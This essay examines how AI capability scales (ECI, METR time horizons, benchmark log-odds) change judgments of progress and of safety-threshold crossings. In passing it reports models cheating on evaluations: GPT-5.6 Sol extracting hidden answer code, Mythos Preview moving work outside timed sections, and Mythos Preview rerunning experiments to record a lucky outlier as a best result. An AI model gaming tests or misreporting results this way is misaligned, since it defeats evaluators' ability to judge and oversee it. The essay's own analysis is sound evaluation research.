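Epoch AI describes its index (ECI) as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. In the fitted model, with the slope Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI, for example, ten more points multiply the odds of success by about 8, whatever the starting level. This describes benchmark scores, which can't confirm the further judgment that the two rises are equally impressive.

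An essay from 2026 argues that AI capability has no good y-axis. It distinguishes two links, one between a score and the skill the test measures, and one between that skill and what people care about. Rankings by score can still hold for what people care about when both links are loose, but equal score gaps reflect equal differences in it only if both links are almost exact. For example, faster runners tend to be better at football, all else equal, yet nobody would measure the gap in ability between two footballers by the difference in their sprint times.

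The author also thinks that item response theory forces a choice between interpretable steps and weaker assumptions. In the one-parameter model, equal steps have a clear meaning, but only as log-odds of answering questions correctly. A model that lets each benchmark have its own rising curve of any shape makes far fewer assumptions but yields only a ranking. The ECI is between the two, since one ECI point changes the odds by different factors on different benchmarks. These factors all still describe test performance.

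People also design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a run of new benchmarks that each cover a narrower range of ability could make slowing progress look steady. The fit can correct for this through the slopes, but only if all the curves have the same shape. According to the essay, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which is relevant to the disputed 2024 acceleration that a later section covers.

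The author concedes that the choice of link function probably matters little for the broad picture. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks on the index, so a chart of ranks looks much the same. A tidy chart is therefore poor evidence that the scale has equal intervals, because ranks don't have them. If a company split one large improvement into 100 small releases, the rank of its best model would rise by 100 places instead of one.

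The essay makes a good case that a well-fitting index doesn't establish its own units. But that doesn't rule out every comparison of gaps, and its author agrees that people can often rank large and small differences without a numerical scale. Larroulet Philippi's point about partial knowledge applies here. A claim that one gain was ten times as large as another can hold even if the scale is quite uncertain, but the comparison of 24 ECI points with 20 can't.

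### The same dispute over school tests

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether mental abilities can be measured in equal units. Joel Michell objected that researchers assume they can and rarely test the assumption. Classical IQ tests, for example, rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the test's designers defined it that way.

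The closest parallel to the ECI is vertical scaling, in which testing specialists link tests for different school grades to follow children's progress on one scale. A test for eight-year-olds and one for fourteen-year-olds have few questions in common, so they link them through the grades in between, much as the ECI links old and new models through shared benchmarks. Some methods stretch the upper part of the scale and others compress it, so the same children can seem to learn faster or slower as they get older, depending on the method. The specialists have little evidence for choosing between these results, even though they often have thousands of children's answers to hundreds of questions, which is far more data than the ECI has.

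The choice of scale can change conclusions that matter for policy. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, studied the gap in reading scores between Black and white children in two American surveys. On the published scales, the gap grew during the first years of school. Bond and Lang then rescaled the scores in plausible ways that kept them in the same order, which reversed the growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. In later work, they tied test scores to how much education children with those scores eventually completed, so the units came from outside the test.

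### Human task time as an outside anchor

In AI, too, the main reply to the scale problem is to use an outside anchor. The claim "This model matches the old one trained with ten times the computing power" depends only on how models rank, so it stays true however we relabel the ability scale. The conversion between capability and computing power can be rough, though. The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply that ten times the training computation adds between 0.28 and 0.46 capability units, depending on which family of Meta's Llama models is used.

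METR's time horizon uses human working time as the anchor. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time human experts take on a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. For most tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. On a task of length t, the curve gives

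odds of success = (h / t)^β

where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are 4:1. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's estimates as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8, so doubling the length of a task multiplies GPT-5's odds of failure by about 1.8.

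Since the curve has only two parameters, the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter. Better results can also lower the 50% horizon. In the 2026 essay, changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes reduced its 50% horizon by about a quarter.

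*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how well its capability scores predict time horizons. It fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models in METR's data, then checked the line on the others. The R-squared was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the log-odds of GPQA Diamond alone. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had too few models in common with METR's data to test, and the median R-squared for the other 18 was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R-squared, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks also involve a lot of programming.

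The fitted line converts a capability C into a time horizon of exp(3.69 × C − 4.58) minutes. This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 30 for o1-mini and 181 for GPT-5. METR measured 137 minutes for GPT-5. o1-mini is about 15% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in minutes, but about halfway in capability units. A steady rise in the ECI and exponential growth in time horizons are therefore nearly the same finding on two scales.

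An R-squared of 0.85 is some evidence that the capability scale isn't badly distorted, because a very poor link function would probably make the relationship with log time curved. But METR's curve is also logistic, with the logarithm of task time in place of a benchmark's difficulty, so the two scales share the disputed assumption and the evidence is weaker than it looks. The study reports this check only for its logistic fit, so we don't know whether capabilities from the clipped line would predict horizons equally well.

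### Whether human time is arbitrary too

Gains measured in human time can be reported in hours or in doublings. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives 50% time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. That increase of about 7 hours is larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but in doublings it is about 1.3, slightly more than the 1.1 between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

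The 2026 essay calls the version in hours implausible as a measure of capability and suggests that it reflects how people work. As a task gets harder for someone, the time it takes them seems to grow exponentially. Research on test-takers supports this, since the logarithms of their completion times tend to follow a bell curve, and less able people take longer by a roughly constant factor. If so, exponential growth in time horizons may correspond to steady growth in ability. METR's use of the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times, is consistent with this.

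The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code. If experts were ten times as fast on every task, all horizons would shrink by the same factor and the number of doublings between models would stay the same. But if experts were twice as fast on one-hour tasks and ten times as fast on 100-hour tasks, a rise in horizon from 1 hour to 100 hours (6.6 doublings) would become a rise from half an hour to 10 hours (4.3 doublings).

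The choice of tasks also affects the measured gain. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore grew by 1.3 or 1.9 doublings, depending on the GPT-4 version, although the models hadn't changed. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise.

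So human time is not a neutral unit of capability. It has a practical meaning that an ECI point lacks, because an employer knows what an hour of work costs. But this meaning applies only to work that resembles METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This is more cautious than the hope that *The “Length” of “Horizons”* attributes to METR, of an "omnibenchmark" that could measure almost any model on almost any task in the same units.

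Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. These comparisons test the conversion from ECI scores to horizons more than METR's own measurements, but they are a good reason not to treat an ECI gain as a specific increase in the length of real work that a model can do.

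### How far the time scale reaches

The time horizon also has a ceiling. METR (2026) reported in February that even its enlarged suite was nearly saturated, and it warns on its public page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Whichever scale they use, evaluators still have to decide whether to score such an attempt as a failure.

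METR published an update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new suite includes much longer tasks, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the added tasks are estimates, so the top of the scale depends partly on judgments about how long people would need. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the interval for Opus 4.6 alone covers about 13 months of progress.

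## Published leaderboard results worked out on every scale

Leaderboards usually publish only total scores, so the 95% intervals below treat each score as coming from a separate sample of questions, which usually makes the intervals too wide. They account for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not for a wrong ceiling or a difference in test conditions.

### MMLU from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1

MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions. The table uses the scores Lee gives and sets the ceiling at 93.5%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

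| Step | Scores | Percentage-point gain | Error ratio | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 → GPT-4o | 86.4% → 88.7% | 2.3 (1.5 to 3.1) | 1.48 (1.29 to 1.69) | 0.42 (0.27 to 0.56) |
| GPT-4o → GPT-4.1 | 88.7% → 90.2% | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.2) | 1.45 (1.21 to 1.75) | 0.39 (0.20 to 0.58) |

The log-odds leave out the 25% floor, which would add about 0.01 to each gain.

GPT-4o looks like the larger advance on all three scales, but the margin varies a lot. The second gain is 65% of GPT-4o's in percentage points and 94% in log-odds, so most of the apparent slowdown disappears on the log-odds scale. Although both gains are clearly above zero, the difference between them is not clearly above zero even in percentage points, where it is 0.8 with an interval from −0.5 to 2.1.

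The comparison also depends on the ceiling:

| Assumed ceiling | Error ratios, first and second step | Log-odds gains, first and second step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.20, 1.15 | 0.21, 0.16 |
| 95.1% | 1.36, 1.31 | 0.33, 0.28 |
| 93.5% | 1.48, 1.45 | 0.42, 0.39 |
| 93% | 1.53, 1.54 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| 92% | 1.70, 1.83 | 0.56, 0.62 |

If the ceiling is below about 93.0%, GPT-4.1 is the larger advance in error ratio, and if it is below about 92.8%, GPT-4.1 is also the larger advance in log-odds. A ceiling of 93.0% is within the sampling margin of the 93.5% estimate, so we can't tell from the error ratios which step was larger.

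The change of prompt matters even more here. OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement reported 88.7% with a prompt that asked the model to reason in writing first. With the older prompt, which had five worked examples and no written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with that older prompt, so the like-for-like gain is 0.8 points, with an error ratio of 1.06. If GPT-4.1's score came from the same prompt as GPT-4o's 88.7%, GPT-4.1 was the larger advance on every scale.

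GPT-4.1's gain over GPT-4o is also larger on the ECI than GPT-4o's gain over GPT-4. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 129.3 (127.0 to 133.3) and GPT-4.1 137.5 (135.3 to 142.0), a gain of about 8 points. GPT-4's value, converted from the original study, is roughly 125, so the earlier gain is about 4 points. The comparison with the MMLU scores is inexact because the ECI value is for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the 88.7% is for the version released in May. Epoch AI also describes GPT-4.1 as optimized for coding, which MMLU hardly tests.

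Measured by time in the lead, GPT-4 itself was the standout release. It topped the index for roughly a year, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The length of a lead is calculated only from ranks and dates, so it would be the same on any order-preserving scale. But how soon competitors released their next models also affects it.

### CyberGym from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview

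CyberGym tests AI agents on reproducing 1,507 known security flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports scores of 0.83 for that model and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because Anthropic rounded the scores to two decimals, the table also shows how much rounding alone could change the gain.

| Measure | Gain | 95% interval | Range from rounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
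| Percentage points | 16 | 13.0 to 19.0 | 15 to 17 |
| Error ratio | 1.94 | 1.70 to 2.22 | 1.86 to 2.03 |
| Log-odds | 0.88 | 0.71 to 1.05 | 0.82 to 0.94 |

The gain is far outside the noise on every scale, and Mythos Preview nearly halved the failures. Judging whether this was an unusually large advance also requires the score of the model before Opus 4.6. If that model scored below 51%, the gain from it to Opus 4.6 would be larger than Mythos Preview's 16-point gain. It would be larger in log-odds only if the model scored below 46%, and in error ratio only if it scored below 36%. For any score between 36% and 51%, which release was the bigger jump would depend on the scale, even though none of the three scores would be near the ceiling.

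Uncertainty about the ceiling affects the CyberGym results less than the MMLU results. If 5% of the CyberGym tasks were impossible, the error ratio would rise from 1.94 to 2.33 and the log-odds gain from 0.88 to 1.06, each about a fifth higher. On MMLU, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 95.1% increases the first log-odds gain by more than half.

The Cyber ECI is a better check on this result than the general index. For its domain indexes, Epoch AI requires a model to have at least two scores between 5% and 95% in that domain, after adjusting for guessing and faulty questions. Mythos Preview's 83% on CyberGym would count toward that minimum, but its 100% on Cybench would not.

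### GPQA Diamond from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

Vals AI tested many OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond before archiving the benchmark in September 2026. It used one prompt with five worked examples and one with none. The table shows four of the models. It omits GPT-5.1 (86.6%) and GPT-5.4 (91.7%), which were released between them and scored about the same as GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 respectively. The four scores correspond to 169.5, 181.5, 184.5 and 188.5 correct answers out of 198, so they are probably averages over the two prompts. The table assumes a ceiling of 100% and no floor.

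| Step | Scores | Percentage-point gain | Error ratio | Log-odds gain | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.2 | 85.6% → 91.7% | 6.1 (−0.2 to 12.3) | 1.73 (0.97 to 3.06) | 0.61 (−0.03 to 1.26) | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | 91.7% → 93.2% | 1.5 (−3.7 to 6.7) | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.44) | 0.22 (−0.53 to 0.96) | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.2% → 95.2% | 2.0 (−2.6 to 6.6) | 1.42 (0.63 to 3.18) | 0.37 (−0.48 to 1.23) | about 3 |

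GPT-5.2 looks like the largest advance in percentage points, error ratio and log-odds. On the ECI, the largest advance looks like GPT-5.5, which made the smallest gain on GPQA Diamond. But GPT-5.4, with an ECI score of 156.2, had already made half of that ECI gain, so if GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 count as separate steps, GPT-5.2 is the largest advance on the ECI as well. The last ECI figure is approximate because it combines a mid-2026 version of the index with the later value of 162 that Jaeho Lee gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ECI steps are also uncertain, since the interval for GPT-5.2 (151.2 to 160.3) includes the estimate for GPT-5.5 (158.6).

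Land and Bikel's six suspicious questions would imply a ceiling of 96.4%. With that ceiling, the error ratios become 2.29, 1.48 and 2.74, and the log-odds gains become 0.90, 0.41 and 1.03, making GPT-5.6 Sol the largest advance on both scales. These differences are within the noise, because no single step is clearly different from zero. Only the total rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly different from zero, at 9.6 points with an interval from 3.9 to 15.3.

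A second evaluator, OpenRouter, got a different pattern with the same models. OpenRouter passes users' requests on to many AI providers, and it tests models as customers receive them. The next table compares the scores from its *GPQA Diamond* (October 2026) with those from Vals AI. The two evaluators may differ in how they count tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Vals AI score | Tokens per question | OpenRouter score | Tokens per question |
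|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 8,200 | 85.7% | 20,900 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.7% | 23,600 | 87.9% | 9,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 6,200 | 93.7% | 10,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% | 4,800 | 92.1% | 3,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 94.4% | 2,100 |

On OpenRouter, the largest advance in the table is GPT-5.5, with 5.8 points and an error ratio of 1.92, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a step backward. No change of scale could reconcile the two series, because they rank GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. For each of the four models with two scores in the table, the run that used more tokens scored higher. Longer reasoning may therefore explain part of the difference, but the pattern isn't reliable, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 both scored slightly higher at Vals AI with fewer tokens.

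The difference is even larger for Claude Fable 5, which scored 93.2% at Vals AI with about 10,300 tokens per question and 86.1% at OpenRouter with about 3,300. This 7-point gap is larger than the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 at Vals AI. The OpenRouter score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across runs. OpenRouter uses such results partly to find faulty connections to a model, so a low score there may reflect a problem with the service.

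A higher effort setting doesn't always raise the score. Artificial Analysis got 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting and 96.1% at the highest, a difference of less than half a question and well within the noise. Both scores are about two points above OpenRouter's for the same model. GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenRouter is 2.3 points, so taking the old model's score from OpenRouter and the new model's from Artificial Analysis would nearly double the apparent gain.

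Indexes that combine many tests show a clearer gain for GPT-6 Astra. Its ECI of 166 is 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scores 53 on its index, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The two indexes use different units, so these gains can't be compared directly. Claude Fable 5.1 ties with GPT-6 Astra on one index and is 2 points behind on the other.

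### FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark with room left

FrontierCode tests whether an AI agent's changes to real software are good enough for the project's maintainers to accept. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a score is a weighted total of points for meeting the maintainers' criteria, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. The error ratio on this test therefore compares missing credit, not failed tasks.

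The next table shows each gain relative to Claude Fable 5.1. The GPQA Diamond scores come from OpenRouter, and the FrontierCode 2.0 scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The FrontierCode intervals assume 100 tasks, the size of the main set in version 1.1. They use the formula for pass-or-fail results, which gives an upper limit on the sampling error when tasks can earn partial credit.

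| New model | Benchmark | Scores | Percentage-point gain | Error ratio | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPQA Diamond | 89.9% → 94.4% | 4.5 (−0.8 to 9.8) | 1.80 (0.89 to 3.66) | 0.64 (−0.12 to 1.40) |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% → 42.8% | 10.4 (−2.9 to 23.7) | 1.18 (0.95 to 1.47) | 0.45 (−0.13 to 1.02) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | GPQA Diamond | 89.9% → 90.4% | 0.5 (−5.4 to 6.4) | 1.05 (0.58 to 1.91) | 0.06 (−0.60 to 0.72) |
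| Claude Opus 5.5 | FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% → 45.5% | 13.1 (−0.3 to 26.5) | 1.24 (0.99 to 1.55) | 0.56 (−0.02 to 1.13) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% → 49.1% | 16.7 (3.3 to 30.1) | 1.33 (1.05 to 1.68) | 0.70 (0.13 to 1.27) |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is more than twice as large on FrontierCode as on GPQA Diamond in percentage points, but smaller in error ratio and log-odds. On every scale, Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 is larger on FrontierCode than on GPQA Diamond. Fable 5.2 has the largest gain of the three models on FrontierCode. This holds on every scale because all three gains start from the same score. Its gain is also the only one whose interval excludes zero, but its 3.6-point lead over Opus 5.5 is well within the noise.

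On OSWorld 2.1, an easier benchmark in Anthropic's table that tests how well models operate a computer, the score rose from 83.5% for Fable 5.1 to 89.3% for Fable 5.2. This gain is smaller than the FrontierCode gain in percentage points (5.8 against 16.7) and in log-odds (0.50 against 0.70), but larger in error ratio (1.54 against 1.33). Whether Fable 5.2 improved more at coding than at using a computer therefore depends on the scale.

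Test conditions also limit these comparisons. In Anthropic's table, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at a medium effort setting, while both Fable models ran at a very high one, so the fact that Carbon trails GPT-6 Astra by 1.7 points doesn't show which is better at its best. The Claude models ran with safeguards that pass some cybersecurity requests to weaker models, which may have lowered their scores because FrontierCode 2.0 includes security patches. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition also ran models in that version through different agent programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, so each score reflects both the model and its program.

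Scores from the two versions of FrontierCode can't form one series. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1, and the grading is stricter. Claude Opus 5.5 drops from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon from 47.5% to 26.3%. The gap between them grows from 7.1 points to 19.2, and from 0.28 to 0.85 in log-odds, although neither model changed. Among the six models Cognition compares on both versions, SWE-2 falls from third to last.

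## Fixed safety thresholds and warning margins

A developer might decide in advance that any model scoring 90% or more on a certain test needs stronger safeguards. Whether a model has reached such a fixed bar doesn't depend on the scale. For any order-preserving transformation f, a score s is at or above a bar b exactly when f(s) is at or above f(b). In log-odds, for example, the 90% bar becomes 2.20.

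A single score falls on the same side of a bar on every scale, but whether an average crosses the bar can depend on the scale, just as rankings based on averages can. Scores of 60% and 99% average 79.5%, just below a bar of 80%, but averaging their log-odds gives the equivalent of 92.4%. Using the highest score instead of the average avoids the problem, because the same score is highest on every scale. Anthropic did this in its automated biology tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reporting the best result from several versions of the model.

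Whether a model crosses a threshold can still depend on noise and test conditions. On one long virology task, Anthropic set the threshold at 0.80. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81, so Mythos Preview crossed the threshold on every scale, but the margin could be due to chance. On a task that measures how much a model can speed up a program, Anthropic treats 200-fold and 300-fold speedups as equivalent to 8 and 40 hours of human work, respectively. Opus 4.6 missed both thresholds with the standard supporting software (190-fold) but passed both with an experimental version (427-fold).

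### How far a model is from the bar

The choice of scale affects claims that a model is close to a threshold and forecasts of when a later model will cross it. Anthropic scores its Novel Compiler task by the pass rate on a set of complex tests and treats 90% as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Opus 4.6 scored 65.8% and Mythos Preview scored 77.2%. The table compares that gain with the distance left to 90%. The log error rate is the natural logarithm of the error rate, so a gain on this scale is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' error rates.

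| Scale | Gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Distance left to 90% | Further steps of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 11.4 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Probit | 0.34 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| Log-odds | 0.56 | 0.98 | 1.7 |
| Log error rate | 0.40 | 0.82 | 2.0 |

If one step is the improvement from its predecessor, Mythos Preview is about one step from the bar in percentage points and two in log error rate. It failed a third less often than its predecessor, and two more reductions of a third would leave a failure rate of 10.2%, almost exactly at the bar. If each step took two months, the bar would be 2.3 months away in percentage points, 3.5 in log-odds and 4.1 in log error rate.

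The choice of the earlier model matters about as much. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69.4%, more than its successor Opus 4.6. If we measure the last step from Opus 4.5 instead, the bar is 1.6 steps away in percentage points, 2.4 in log-odds and 2.8 in log error rate. A forecaster could therefore report any figure from 1.1 to 2.8 steps without making an arithmetic error.

One of Anthropic's biology trials gives nearly the same spread. Biologists used a model to help write a laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic would consider an average below 1.8 failures notable. The average was 6.6 for the group using Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for the group using Mythos Preview. If that improvement counts as one step, the threshold is another 1.1 steps away by number of failures, 1.7 in log-odds and 2.0 in log error rate. The groups had only 10 and 12 members, so the size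 of the step is very uncertain.

Log-odds can give an earlier crossing date than percentage points. If a model improves from 10% to 20% and the bar is at 35%, the remaining distance is 1.5 times the last gain in percentage points but 0.95 times the last gain in log-odds. In general, log-odds predict a later crossing than percentage points when all the scores are above 50%, and an earlier one when all are below. A forecaster with a long series of past scores can check which scale would have predicted them best. With only two or three scores, it is better to give the range of dates across the scales.

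### Setting a warning margin

Developers often want a warning before a model reaches a safety threshold. A simple rule is to start preparing safeguards when the model scores within five percentage points of the threshold. This margin is 0.20 in log-odds for a threshold of 55% and 0.46 for a threshold of 90%. If capability grows steadily in log-odds, the rule gives more than twice as much warning at the higher threshold.

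The margin between the warning score and the safety threshold should be at least as large as the gain a developer expects between one test and the next. Otherwise, a model could be below the warning score at one test and above the threshold at the next. The table shows the warning score required if the largest expected gain were as big as the one on Novel Compiler.

| Bar | Warning score from percentage points | From log-odds | From log error rate |
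|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43.6% | 41.0% | 32.6% |
| 90% | 78.6% | 83.7% | 85.0% |

A five-point margin would be too small in every case except the 90% bar in log error rate, where it would be barely large enough. The most cautious warning score is the lowest in each row, which comes from log error rate for the 55% bar and from percentage points for the 90% bar. A developer who doesn't know which scale best describes progress can use the lowest score, though some warnings will then come early.

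Once the developer has chosen a warning score, it is a fixed threshold too, so a model crosses it at the same time on every scale. The scale matters only while the developer is choosing that score.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes alert thresholds, which are meant to show that a model may reach a dangerous capability level before the next full assessment. They can draw on expert assessments as well as test results. The company may test more often or move an alert threshold if faster progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. It may also update a threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still "distant" from the dangerous level. That could be sensible, but the judgment of distance depends on the scale used. If a company moves a warning score after seeing the result, it should publish the old and new values and explain how it measured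 the distance.

### What a rule-out evaluation can show

A rule-out evaluation is a test that a developer uses to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The developer first has to show that any model with the capability would pass, so that failing is evidence that a model lacks it. Anthropic used its AI research tasks, including Novel Compiler, in this way because it thought that a model able to speed up AI research dramatically would need the skills they test. A model that passes may still lack the dangerous capability, because the capability may also require skills that the model doesn't have.

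The argument fails if the model could have passed under better conditions, as Opus 4.6 did on the speedup task with different software. It also fails if the test's ceiling is below the threshold. If more than 10% of the Novel Compiler tests were impossible to pass, no model could reach 90%, and even a very dangerous one would seem safe.

Once a benchmark is saturated, it can no longer support the argument that a model falls short of the dangerous level. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview and the models just before it exceeded the top human performance thresholds across the suite. A different scale can't fix this, because a score above the threshold stays above it, and a perfect score, such as the one on Cybench, stays perfect. Raising the threshold works only if the developer can argue that every dangerous model would pass the new one too. Otherwise, a model could fail the harder test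 and still be dangerous.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic stopped reporting tasks scored between 0 and 1 because they no longer distinguished recent models. It kept the tasks it described as having unbounded scores, although one of them, Novel Compiler, has a pass rate that can't exceed 100%. Anthropic reported these results only to compare models and didn't use them in its decision under its safety policy, so crossing 90% would have had no formal effect. In September 2026, Anthropic did not run the suite on Claude Mythos 5.1.

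### What replaces a saturated test

An unbounded score can keep rising, so it can still show which of two strong models did better, but the relative size of gains still depends on the scale. On Anthropic's task of speeding up the training of a language model, Opus 4.5 achieved a speedup of 16.5 times, Opus 4.6 34 times, and Mythos Preview 51.9 times. The two gains are almost equal as differences (17.5 and 17.9), but the second is smaller as a ratio (1.53, compared with 2.06) and as a share of the original running time saved (1.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1).

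Forecasts for unbounded scores have the same problem. If the bar were a 100-fold speedup, Mythos Preview would be 2.7 steps away by differences but only 1.5 by ratios. It's also harder to say which speedup would be dangerous, because once models have beaten the human reference points, there is no natural maximum or human pass mark to base a bar on. Cheating can also inflate these scores. In some attempts at this task, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded those attempts and had people check the best results.

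Developers can ask about the capability of concern more directly by surveying their staff. With most of its autonomy tests saturated, Anthropic based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Of the 18 it surveyed for Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its supporting software.

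Even if these 18 were a random sample of staff, one yes in 18 would be compatible with 1% to 26% of all staff agreeing. Someone also has to decide how many yes answers would cross the threshold. The employees also work for the company whose model they are judging. When Anthropic discussed the question with respondents for the previous model, the numbers fell. It suspected the same would happen this time, but it didn't hold those discussions. If a company follows up only on worrying answers, the results will tend to look more reassuring than they should.

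In the end, Anthropic relied mostly on expert judgment. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for these decisions, concluded from staff experience that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic supported this with examples of poor work, including one in which the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement, and then recorded an outlier as a new best. Such examples can reveal weaknesses that a test with clear answers misses. But Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to make the basis for the judgment clear to outsiders, and it gives no scale for measuring how close the model is.

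By September, Anthropic also had a new test with a fixed threshold, called CoBench. A model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and must find the causes of real problems that engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model can't. This is another rule-out evaluation, with the same weaknesses. For example, if the grading rejected more than 15% of correct answers, even a model that could fully replace the staff would score below 85%. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

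### How the frameworks state their thresholds

Company safety policies usually have two kinds of threshold. The first, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* calls a capability threshold, is the level of capability at which a model would need new safeguards. The second is a score on an individual test that helps the company judge whether a model has reached that level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its capability thresholds in words. It tracks areas in which AI could cause severe harm and divides dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't discuss the tests in detail.

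In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. One way for a model to reach that level is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI based its conclusion on test results and expert assessments, and it tightened security without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the level. This is a cautious way to respond when an evaluation can no longer rule out a capability level, because the missing evidence leads to more safeguards.

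Google DeepMind also describes its main levels in words. A model reaches one of them if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Test scores can contribute to an alert, but the company also considers other evidence when deciding whether a model has reached a level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company's framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

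Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, which the next section covers.

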